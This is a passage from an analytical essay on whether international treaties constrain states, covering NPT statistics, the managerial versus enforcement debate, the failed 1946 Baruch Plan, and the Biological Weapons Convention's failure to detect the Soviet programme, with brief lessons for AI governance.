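The same problem is worse for the NPT, where there are fewer cases and governments hide their programmes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's tally of 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Because so few countries have sought a bomb, these studies draw on many of the same cases, and reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change a result. A study with so little data can also easily miss a real effect.

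Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study, which covered 1970 to 2000, used matching much as Simmons and Hopkins had. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, almost a sixfold difference.

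CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Some countries joined because they had no interest in a bomb. Others wanted one but gave it up under pressure or in exchange for civil nuclear technology. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it but found leaving too conspicuous. The treaty constrained the second and third groups but not the first, and all three look the same in the data. A country that wants a bomb also has good reason to pose as one that does not. CSIS calls this a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term borrowed from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, meaning that even plentiful and accurate data of this kind would not isolate the cause.

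Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate would still have some value, because their checks suggest that only a quite large unmeasured influence could reverse the finding. But a government's secret wish for a bomb could be that large an influence.

The skeptics' count of new nuclear states is weaker evidence than any of these studies because it makes no comparison. It also includes Israel, which probably built its first devices before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Like India and Pakistan, Israel stayed outside the treaty, so none of the three broke a promise under it. Their bombs show that the treaty could not attract some of the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons. But a clean record among members would also be weak evidence that the treaty works. If countries that want a bomb stay out, the members would probably have a clean record even under a treaty that constrained nobody.

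CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963 and nine do now. Supporters of the treaty often cite President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but Kennedy may have been wrong about how many countries wanted a bomb.

Members that sought a bomb anyway are more informative, since they show that the treaty did not attract only states with no interest in one. CSIS names Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. Of these, only North Korea tested a weapon, in 2006, three years after it left the treaty. It evidently preferred to build one without inspectors in the country, which suggests that inspections were an obstacle, but the treaty's exit clause let it avoid them.

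Inspectors failed in Iraq, where coalition forces discovered after the 1991 war that the country had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb, and experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA responded by looking for undeclared facilities as well as checking declared ones, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which strengthens inspections in countries that accept it. It still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors did better in Iran, where a series of IAEA reports from 2003 described a large secret programme in detail, and in Libya, where they verified that the government had given up its programme.

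The NPT contains no penalties, so a review that counts only penalties written into a treaty would class it as unenforced. But other states have used sanctions and air strikes against members that cheated. CSIS argues that the treaty helps these states decide when to act, and that fear of detection probably deters countries from starting a weapons programme, though nobody can observe this effect directly.

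This partly supports the *Free Beacon*'s claim that American power did more than the treaty. War ended Iraq's programme and an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor, and inspectors had not given adequate warning of either programme. But the effects of American protection and the treaty are hard to separate among the allies that did not acquire a bomb, because most of them had both. CSIS also points to Argentina and Brazil, which joined after the Cold War, when the superpowers no longer had rival blocs to control. The record suggests that inspections made cheating harder to hide, but that stopping a determined cheat still required another state willing to use sanctions or force.

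## Does high compliance show that a treaty constrains?

Only a handful of the NPT's members have sought nuclear weapons, and governments appear to keep most of their other treaties too. Simmons notes that even some leading realists, who think states follow power and interest rather than law, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. Few treaties contain penalties, so if states keep them anyway, Poirier and Hoffman may be wrong that most treaties need penalties to be worth the effort.

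### Compliance without punishment

*On Compliance*, by the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), makes the best-known argument that treaties work mostly without punishment. They doubt that anyone could measure compliance. They ask, for instance, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. So they assume that states are generally inclined to keep their treaties, and give reasons to find this plausible.

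Officials have limited time, and following an agreed rule takes less of it than repeatedly working out whether to break it. States also join only the treaties they accept, usually after long negotiations that adjust the text to what members want. And governments feel bound by law. Without the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States would have answered a Soviet system with a military move of its own. Once the treaty was signed, a Soviet breach would have damaged relations between the two countries on every subject.

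The managerial school, meaning Chayes and Chayes and the scholars who agree with them, holds that most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to do what it promised, or social and economic changes may prevent it from complying. The school argues that punishment solves none of these problems, and that sanctions are costly and hard to organise. It recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing. It asks only for an "acceptable" level of compliance.

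Chayes and Chayes recognise that compliance is not the same as effectiveness. On the evidence they had, members of the International Whaling Commission fully complied with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Orchestras that play easier music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member checking whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The musicians make few mistakes in either district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces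 by Haydn, so she can learn little from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

Governments choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break. High compliance could therefore mean that states will honor any treaty they sign, or that they sign only treaties that are easy to honor. Telling these apart requires knowing a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating what states would have done from the situation at signing or from the trend in earlier years.

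Chayes and Chayes come close to conceding the point. They write that when governments doubt that others will comply, essential parties may refuse strict rules, which may lead to a looser agreement. They think a loose agreement can be the start of more serious cooperation. Downs and colleagues think governments won't move beyond loose agreements if they follow the managerial school's advice and neglect enforcement.

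### Why deeper cuts need more punishment

Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100% and agree to cut it by the same percentage. Each government gains when the other cuts its tariff but would rather keep its own, because protected industries reward it politically. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does best by cheating while the other complies, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both comply.

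A small tariff cut gives each country little reason to cheat. Each starts at the tariff it prefers, given the other's tariff, so moving slightly away from it does almost no harm, while the other country's cut brings a clear gain. A deep cut takes each government far from the tariff it wants, so cheating is more tempting. For small cuts, the formula in the paper's appendix implies that doubling the cut roughly doubles the treaty's benefit and quadruples the extra gain from cheating.

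If one country cheats, the other puts its tariff back up for a number of periods, during which the cheater loses the benefits of the treaty. Both countries value a benefit one period away at 95% of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.95). A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19%. Both results depend on the example's numbers and are not estimates for real tariffs.

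A simpler calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose cheating brings a single gain of g, and each later period of punishment costs the cheater c. With a discount factor of δ, a punishment lasting T periods deters cheating if

c(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ g

Take δ = 0.95, g = 10 and c = 3. Three periods of punishment cost the cheater 3 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86), or about 8.1 in today's terms, which is less than the gain of 10. A fourth period brings the cost to 10.6, which is enough. The other rows of this table come from the same formula:

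| Gain from cheating (g) | Cost of each punishment period (c) | Periods needed (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 8 |
| 90 | 5 | 58 |
| 100 | 5 | No number is enough |

The sum in brackets never exceeds 0.95/0.05, or 19, however long the punishment lasts. Even permanent punishment will therefore not deter cheating if the gain from it is more than 19c.

Members can raise this limit by making each period of punishment harsher, for example by withholding cooperation on other subjects. Downs and colleagues stress that the penalty need not resemble the offence or match the harm to the victim, so long as the cheater loses at least as much as it gained. Slow detection lowers the limit. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra period, the cheater collects g twice and the punishment starts later, so the largest gain that permanent punishment can deter falls from 19c to about 9.3c. Deep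 agreements therefore need monitoring as well as penalties. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) similarly argue in *Information and International Agreements* that compliance is easy when states promise what they would do anyway, but that states that want deeper cooperation usually fear violations and need accurate information about each other.

### Missiles and warships

The model applies only if governments face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to cheat. Some treaties create no such temptation. Nobody gains by ignoring agreed procedures for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, so those rules need no penalties. The managerial school thinks temptation matters less in most treaties than game theorists suppose. Downs and colleagues reason that if the school is right, many treaties should have changed states' plans dramatically without enforcement.

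They looked for such treaties in American arms control since 1945 and found few. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. Both could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required fewer launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, could rise by 50–70%.

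Later treaties went much deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) abolished a whole class of missiles. START, signed in 1991, cut the two sides' strategic missiles and bombers by about 30% and their warheads by 40%. Neither treaty had formal penalties, and Downs and colleagues admit they have no easy answer to this. They suggest that the cuts may be shallower than they look, because their depth is measured against what a political system that no longer exists would have done. They write that nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

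This argument is more convincing for START, which the Soviet Union signed in its last months, than for the INF Treaty, which it signed four years before it broke up. In both cases, we can only guess what Moscow would have done without a treaty. The argument also makes the theory hard to refute, since one can call any deep treaty shallow by supposing that its members would have changed course anyway.

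A better defence is that both treaties, like the NPT, had informal enforcement. Inspectors could look for violations, and either side could rearm if the other cheated. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, an accusation Russia denied. If the accusation was right, the threat of withdrawal did not deter Russia in the end.

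Downs and colleagues also dispute the claim that breaches are rarely deliberate. Their main military example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers in the 1920s. It allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so ambiguity explains part of the trouble over Japan's island bases, but it can hardly explain the oversized cruisers. Their example of the battleship Yamato, which was 95% heavier than Japan announced, does not work because Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

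The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about or suspected. More openness would have helped with detection but not with the domestic politics.

Downs and colleagues do not claim that the naval treaty was typical. The rules on oil pollution from tankers are more useful for comparing the two views, because they changed within one regime, which the managerial school regards as a model of its approach. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied despite the expense. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, which supports the managerial emphasis on openness. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of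 detention cost its operator about $20,000. Because checking became easier at the same time as penalties increased, the case does not show which mattered more.

### Depth and penalties in fifty environmental agreements

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a broader test in which he and his colleagues read the texts of 50 multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify with confidence. The remaining ten referred to specific sanctions or ways of imposing them, including fines or enforcement in domestic courts and law.

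The team then scored every agreement for depth and for strength of enforcement. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, as the tariff model predicts.

Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude". The team scored how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was created, not how much the text demanded, so an ambitious treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow. The correlation may mean that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, or that penalties make treaties achieve more. Selection could also explain it, as it could explain Poirier and Hoffman's finding on penalties.

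Compliance rates also count changes that would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues argued that this was largely true of the Montreal Protocol, and they accept that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have together done more to increase cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

The managerial school's statistics showing that international bodies rarely punish anyone are no more conclusive. As Downs replies, a threat that works is seldom carried out, so punishment would be rare whether enforcement was irrelevant or highly effective.

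Innocent explanations for breaches are also hard to verify. Negotiators sometimes leave wording vague because they cannot agree on anything clearer, and a government that lacks the staff to carry out a treaty may have chosen not to hire them. Downs suggests a way to check whether vague wording was accidental. If it was, governments should be eager to clarify the text once a problem appears, and should usually manage it easily. If they left it vague because they disagreed, they will probably disagree again.

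### Why strong agreements are harder to reach

Making an agreement more enforceable can also make it harder to conclude. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments must agree on a deal's terms before they can enforce it. If they expect everyone to cheat, the terms hardly matter and they have no reason to bargain seriously. But if they expect the deal to last for decades, slightly better terms will benefit them every year, so they have reason to hold out.

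In Fearon's model, two states would both gain from an agreement but prefer different versions, and each waits for the other to give in. In one of his examples, each state's preferred version is worth 20% more to it than the other, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest case the model allows, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. His formula implies that the average wait would be two years if they discounted the future by 5%. In the punishment example above, the same change means that permanent punishment can deter cheating that gains a state up to 19c, rather than 9c. Governments that care more about the future can therefore sustain deeper agreements but may take longer to reach them.

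The delay depends partly on the assumption that only two versions are possible. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if the two sides can propose compromises and know each other's bottom line, but they make no clear prediction if the sides don't know it. When many countries negotiate, a government that holds out also risks being left behind. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during the talks on the Single European Act, a European Community treaty of the 1980s.

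Fearon applies the argument to the Cold War. Monitoring was a real obstacle to arms control in the 1950s, because the Soviet Union expected inspectors to spy and refused to admit them. When the American envoy Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." But US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also believed that the Soviet economy could not keep up an arms race indefinitely, and he did not want to give up that bargaining advantage for little in return. By the time of the first SALT talks, satellites could do much of the monitoring, and the main difficulty was who would back down over missile defences and over which missiles to count.

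Fearon doubts that Downs and colleagues have shown that weak enforcement kept the superpowers from deeper arms cuts. If it had, their leaders should have been unhappy about the deals they were missing and looked for ways to enforce them. He acknowledges that his own evidence is biased in the other direction. Governments seldom bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable, so studies of actual negotiations tend to find that bargaining was the main obstacle. He also offers only a preliminary test of his theory, because it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future.

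### When compliance is informative

High compliance shows that members' behaviour matches the rules. That may be all anyone wants from an agreement on emergencies at sea, but the compliance rate can be misleading for a treaty meant to restrain its members. Suppose ten countries would each emit the same amount without a treaty. If a treaty requires each to emit 2% less and all ten comply, total emissions fall by 2%. If it instead requires each to emit 40% less, and six comply while the rest do nothing, compliance is only 60% but total emissions fall by 24%.

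Compliance is better evidence of constraint when a government keeps a promise that has become inconvenient. Even then, it may have acted out of fear of retaliation rather than obligation. Such cases may be uncommon. Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether the United States would keep it.

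## Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

States never agreed to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, so compliance never became a question. Diplomats argued over the plan at the United Nations for more than three years, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb before they stopped.

### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the UN created a twelve-country Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. To prepare, the US State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of their report, which appeared in March.

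The Acheson–Lilienthal report held that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant could watch everything and still not know what the work was for. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and every other facility with military uses (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research, using fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

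The report contained no punishments. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for the US Congress, recounts that the report's backers saw the scheme as a warning device. The consultants estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. The other members could go to war with conventional weapons in the meantime.

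The scheme also relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists attacked the idea as impractical soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that history has not borne it out. The scheme would have had this technical flaw even if Moscow had accepted the report.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and the plan he announced on 14 June 1946 differed from that report in several ways. Baruch's plan left mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's supervision. It also promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

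This reversed American policy. A year earlier, while governments were drafting the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on a veto for itself because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. Wu suggests several reasons for the change, including fear of the bomb and distrust of the Soviet Union, which was already using its veto often. Baruch may also have sought the strictest possible control of the bomb because the Secretary of State had refused to let him propose abolishing all weapons.

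Both American versions would have taken effect in stages. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they feared it would signal distrust of Moscow, but Acheson's committee insisted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted explicit stages to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The first step was a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones. The United States would then hand over information and plants as the Authority became ready for them. It would give up its bombs once effective safeguards were working, but it named no date.

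### Ban first or control first

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. One committee would then organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries kept the ban.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
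|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Survey of raw materials | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | United States gives them up at some later stage | United States gives them up once safeguards work | United States destroys them within three months |
| Response to violations | None specified; other states get a warning | Security Council punishes, with no veto | States punish violators under their own laws; Council veto stays |

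OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, records that Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The commission's scientists reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible, and left the political questions to others. In December the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But only the Security Council could take the matter further, and the Soviet Union had a veto there.

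The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. The commission turned down twelve Soviet amendments and produced a second report, which the Soviet Union voted against. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks in November.

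### Had both sides already decided?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's plan cannot explain that decision. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". So late a recollection may be unreliable, and the remark about Truman leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had expected Truman to disarm. The Soviet programme did not rule out a deal either, since the Americans were also building bombs while they negotiated.

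Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, are better evidence because they date from the negotiations. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were making the same criticism, and asked to add a clause on permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days. The clause was a real concession on paper, but it placed the inspectors within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The cables show that Stalin and Molotov cared how the Soviet position looked, but the Wilson Center post cautions that this does not mean they wanted an agreement or thought one was possible.

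Moscow also managed what the Soviet public heard. The American ambassador in Moscow reported in a telegram that Soviet newspapers had quoted most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described the contents of Baruch's plan (Smith, 1946, *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*).

The American side was hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. That July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Failure also seemed to carry little risk, because Groves was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, though it took only four.

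*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer later dismissed the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". American cynicism explains why Washington did so little to find out what Moscow might accept, but it does not show that any terms would have been acceptable to both governments.

### What a better plan could have fixed

The clause abolishing the Security Council veto would have been the easiest part of the plan to drop. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all pointed out that it achieved little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council decided, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not make them. The clause also let Moscow defend the UN Charter instead of explaining its objections to inspection.

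In 1947 the Soviet Union offered an opening on the veto by proposing that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote. The Americans did not explore which decisions that might cover. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness, although by Wu's own account Baruch had already resigned, after the December vote. Even a compromise on the veto would have left the two sides disagreeing about ownership, inspection and the order of the stages.

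The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked Moscow to reveal both at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. The Soviet proposal put a ban on atomic weapons before inspection, which shifted the risk to the United States. It had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so an early ban would have removed the main American counterweight before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

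A fairer timetable was possible. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs when the survey began, or to reveal its stockpile in exchange for the Soviet data. An American draft of December 1945 had let later stages begin before earlier ones were complete. But revealing the stockpile would have shown Moscow how weak the American threat was. The United States had around seven bombs in January 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947. Secrecy was so tight that few people in Washington knew this, and the figure shocked even Truman when he learned it.

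Any timetable would also have left a period in which one side had given up more than the other. In 1947 the negotiators could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans cared most about the nuclear fuel inside, which could be reused in another bomb, while the Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons. Moscow also still insisted that a ban come first. University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* lists a November 1948 directive that called production quotas useless without a prior ban.

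Inspection was the hardest part to redesign. The commission's majority wanted inspectors to move freely throughout every member's territory. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants but not resident inspectors, and it proposed little for finding hidden plants. International ownership was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but it would have put foreigners in charge of plants on Soviet soil. Skobel'tsyn expected that the United States would, in practice, control any international authority that owned the plants.

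Soviet fears had some basis. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and planners held back partly because they did not know where the targets were. Inspectors who could reassure Washington would also have revealed those locations. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

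Soviet resistance to inspection later weakened. By 1963 Khrushchev was willing to admit a few inspectors, and the 1987 missile treaty let them into Soviet bases. By then both countries had the bomb, so an inspector's report could no longer help one of them preserve a monopoly. That may be only part of the explanation, since Stalin was also dead and satellites had already exposed much of what the Soviet Union had once hidden.

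### The weaker agency of 1957

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme revived the idea of an international atomic agency, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the dangerous plants, whereas the IAEA only oversees plants that belong to states or companies. Summerscales notes that uranium had turned out to be more common than expected, so owning every mine was no longer practical.

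The IAEA also required much less of the superpowers, since neither had to give up any weapons. The Soviet Union denounced Eisenhower's programme as propaganda but joined the agency. In Downs and colleagues' terms, states replaced a very deep proposal with a shallow one. Inspections came to support a demanding promise only later, when countries without the bomb agreed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire it. The IAEA's survival is therefore poor evidence that better drafting would have saved the Baruch Plan. The agency succeeded partly because it left out the dispute that had defeated the plan, and the superpowers went on to build more than 50,000 warheads.

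### What the case says about powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the proposals to draw lessons for technologies such as AI, find it remarkable that they got as far as they did. Within a year of Hiroshima, a plan for an international body to own a whole industry had become official American policy. Fear of the bomb, the recent war and prominent scientists all helped. But the coalition behind the plan was fragile. Some backers wanted to prevent an arms race, while others, who wanted to please the public or embarrass Moscow, lost interest when the talks stalled. Secrecy made matters worse by letting Groves win arguments with information his opponents could not see.

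They nevertheless call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. Only unlikely circumstances might have changed it, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries.

They also warn that this is a single case with limited Soviet sources, and that AI differs from atomic energy in ways that mostly make control harder. They mention the leading role of companies, as Fujimoto and Benz do, and the fact that AI is already in use around the world. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but nobody can see a similar plateau for AI. On the other hand, they judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less fundamentally opposed than in 1946, and that these powers knew more about each other.

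Summerscales, writing in a Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine in January 2026, cites their study for the view that secrecy breeds mistrust and discourages cooperation. The article quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at the laboratory, who asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Lewis concludes that preventing an arms race requires a large international coalition acting in good faith. His conclusion is more hopeful than the study. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, did not.

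### Mostly the problem, partly the plan

The Baruch Plan failed mostly because of the structure of the problem. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build one. Neither trusted the other to disarm, and the inspections that might have replaced trust would have exposed the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to attack. The plan's design made agreement even less likely. Moscow could respectably object to the veto clause, and it had good reason to reject the one-sided first stage. Capture and enforcement played no part because the regime was never created.

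The weakness of this diagnosis is that nobody made Stalin a better offer, so we don't know whether he would have accepted one. Much of the blame would shift to the plan's design if a Soviet document from before the 1949 test showed that officials had seriously considered halting the bomb programme in return for an early end to American production. Private instructions to accept resident inspectors if the Americans gave way on the veto would have the same effect. An order from Stalin to keep building the bomb regardless of what the Americans conceded would almost rule out the design as a cause.

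## Why did the ban on biological weapons not stop the Soviet programme?

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because the plan would have let foreign inspectors into the country. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had no inspectors. The following year it began to expand its biological weapons programme into the largest in history.

### A ban without inspectors

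The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. It had 189 members by September 2025, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

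The treaty bans any microbe or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that peaceful purposes cannot justify, instead of listing banned germs. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. It covers even organisms that nobody could make in 1972, but it also makes violations hard to prove, since a vaccine plant and an anthrax plant can use the same fermenters.

A member that suspects a breach can consult the other government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto any investigation of itself. No member asked the Council to investigate until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

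In 1986 members also agreed to send each other annual reports, which now cover subjects including their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The agreement is politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks the reports. As of September 2025, the highest number of reports submitted for a single year was 113.

Governments accepted so little partly because they thought they were giving up little. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and that President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and Britain doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The treaty therefore required almost nothing of the United States that Nixon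 had not already done. It required much more of the Soviet Union, which had a large programme and wanted to keep it.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The expansion ran through Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts its workforce at more than 50,000. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that Biopreparat employed closer to 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about twice as many. Biopreparat produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. It also kept several factories ready to switch to weapons production in a crisis, so a visitor at any other time would have seen mostly idle equipment.

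In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but it never took the matter to the Security Council. Western scientists disagreed for years about the cause. In 1992 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had thought the meat story plausible, led a team to Sverdlovsk, which found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

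The United States had also damaged its own credibility. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia, but scientists who examined samples of the alleged "yellow rain" found that they were largely bee droppings. Without neutral investigators, other governments had little way to tell which American accusations were sound.

Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek reached the United States in 1992. Pasechnik gave Washington and London far more information about the programme than they had had about Sverdlovsk, yet they raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they were negotiating German reunification and arms cuts with him and did not want to weaken him.

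In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an offensive programme, ordered its closure and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In its declaration to the other members, Russia dated the programme from 1946 to March 1992. By its own account, then, Moscow had been in breach for all 17 years that the treaty had been in force, and it faced no formal penalty.

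### Would inspectors have caught it?

Wasil and colleagues write that the convention failed to detect Biopreparat because it lacked robust verification and relied on self-reporting. Later visits to Soviet and Russian sites suggest that inspectors would have helped, but perhaps less than their explanation implies.

In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, guided by what the defector Pasechnik had told them. They saw test chambers and production capacity that made little sense for civilian work, and left convinced that the programme was offensive. But they found no weapons, and their hosts had a peaceful explanation for everything. Without a defector's help, inspectors might not have known which buildings to ask to see.

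In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open sites to each other. Teams visited civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military ones, and the process lapsed. Western inspectors never entered the main military laboratories, even though Yeltsin had already admitted to the programme and Russia badly wanted Western aid. Brezhnev's government would hardly have allowed more access.

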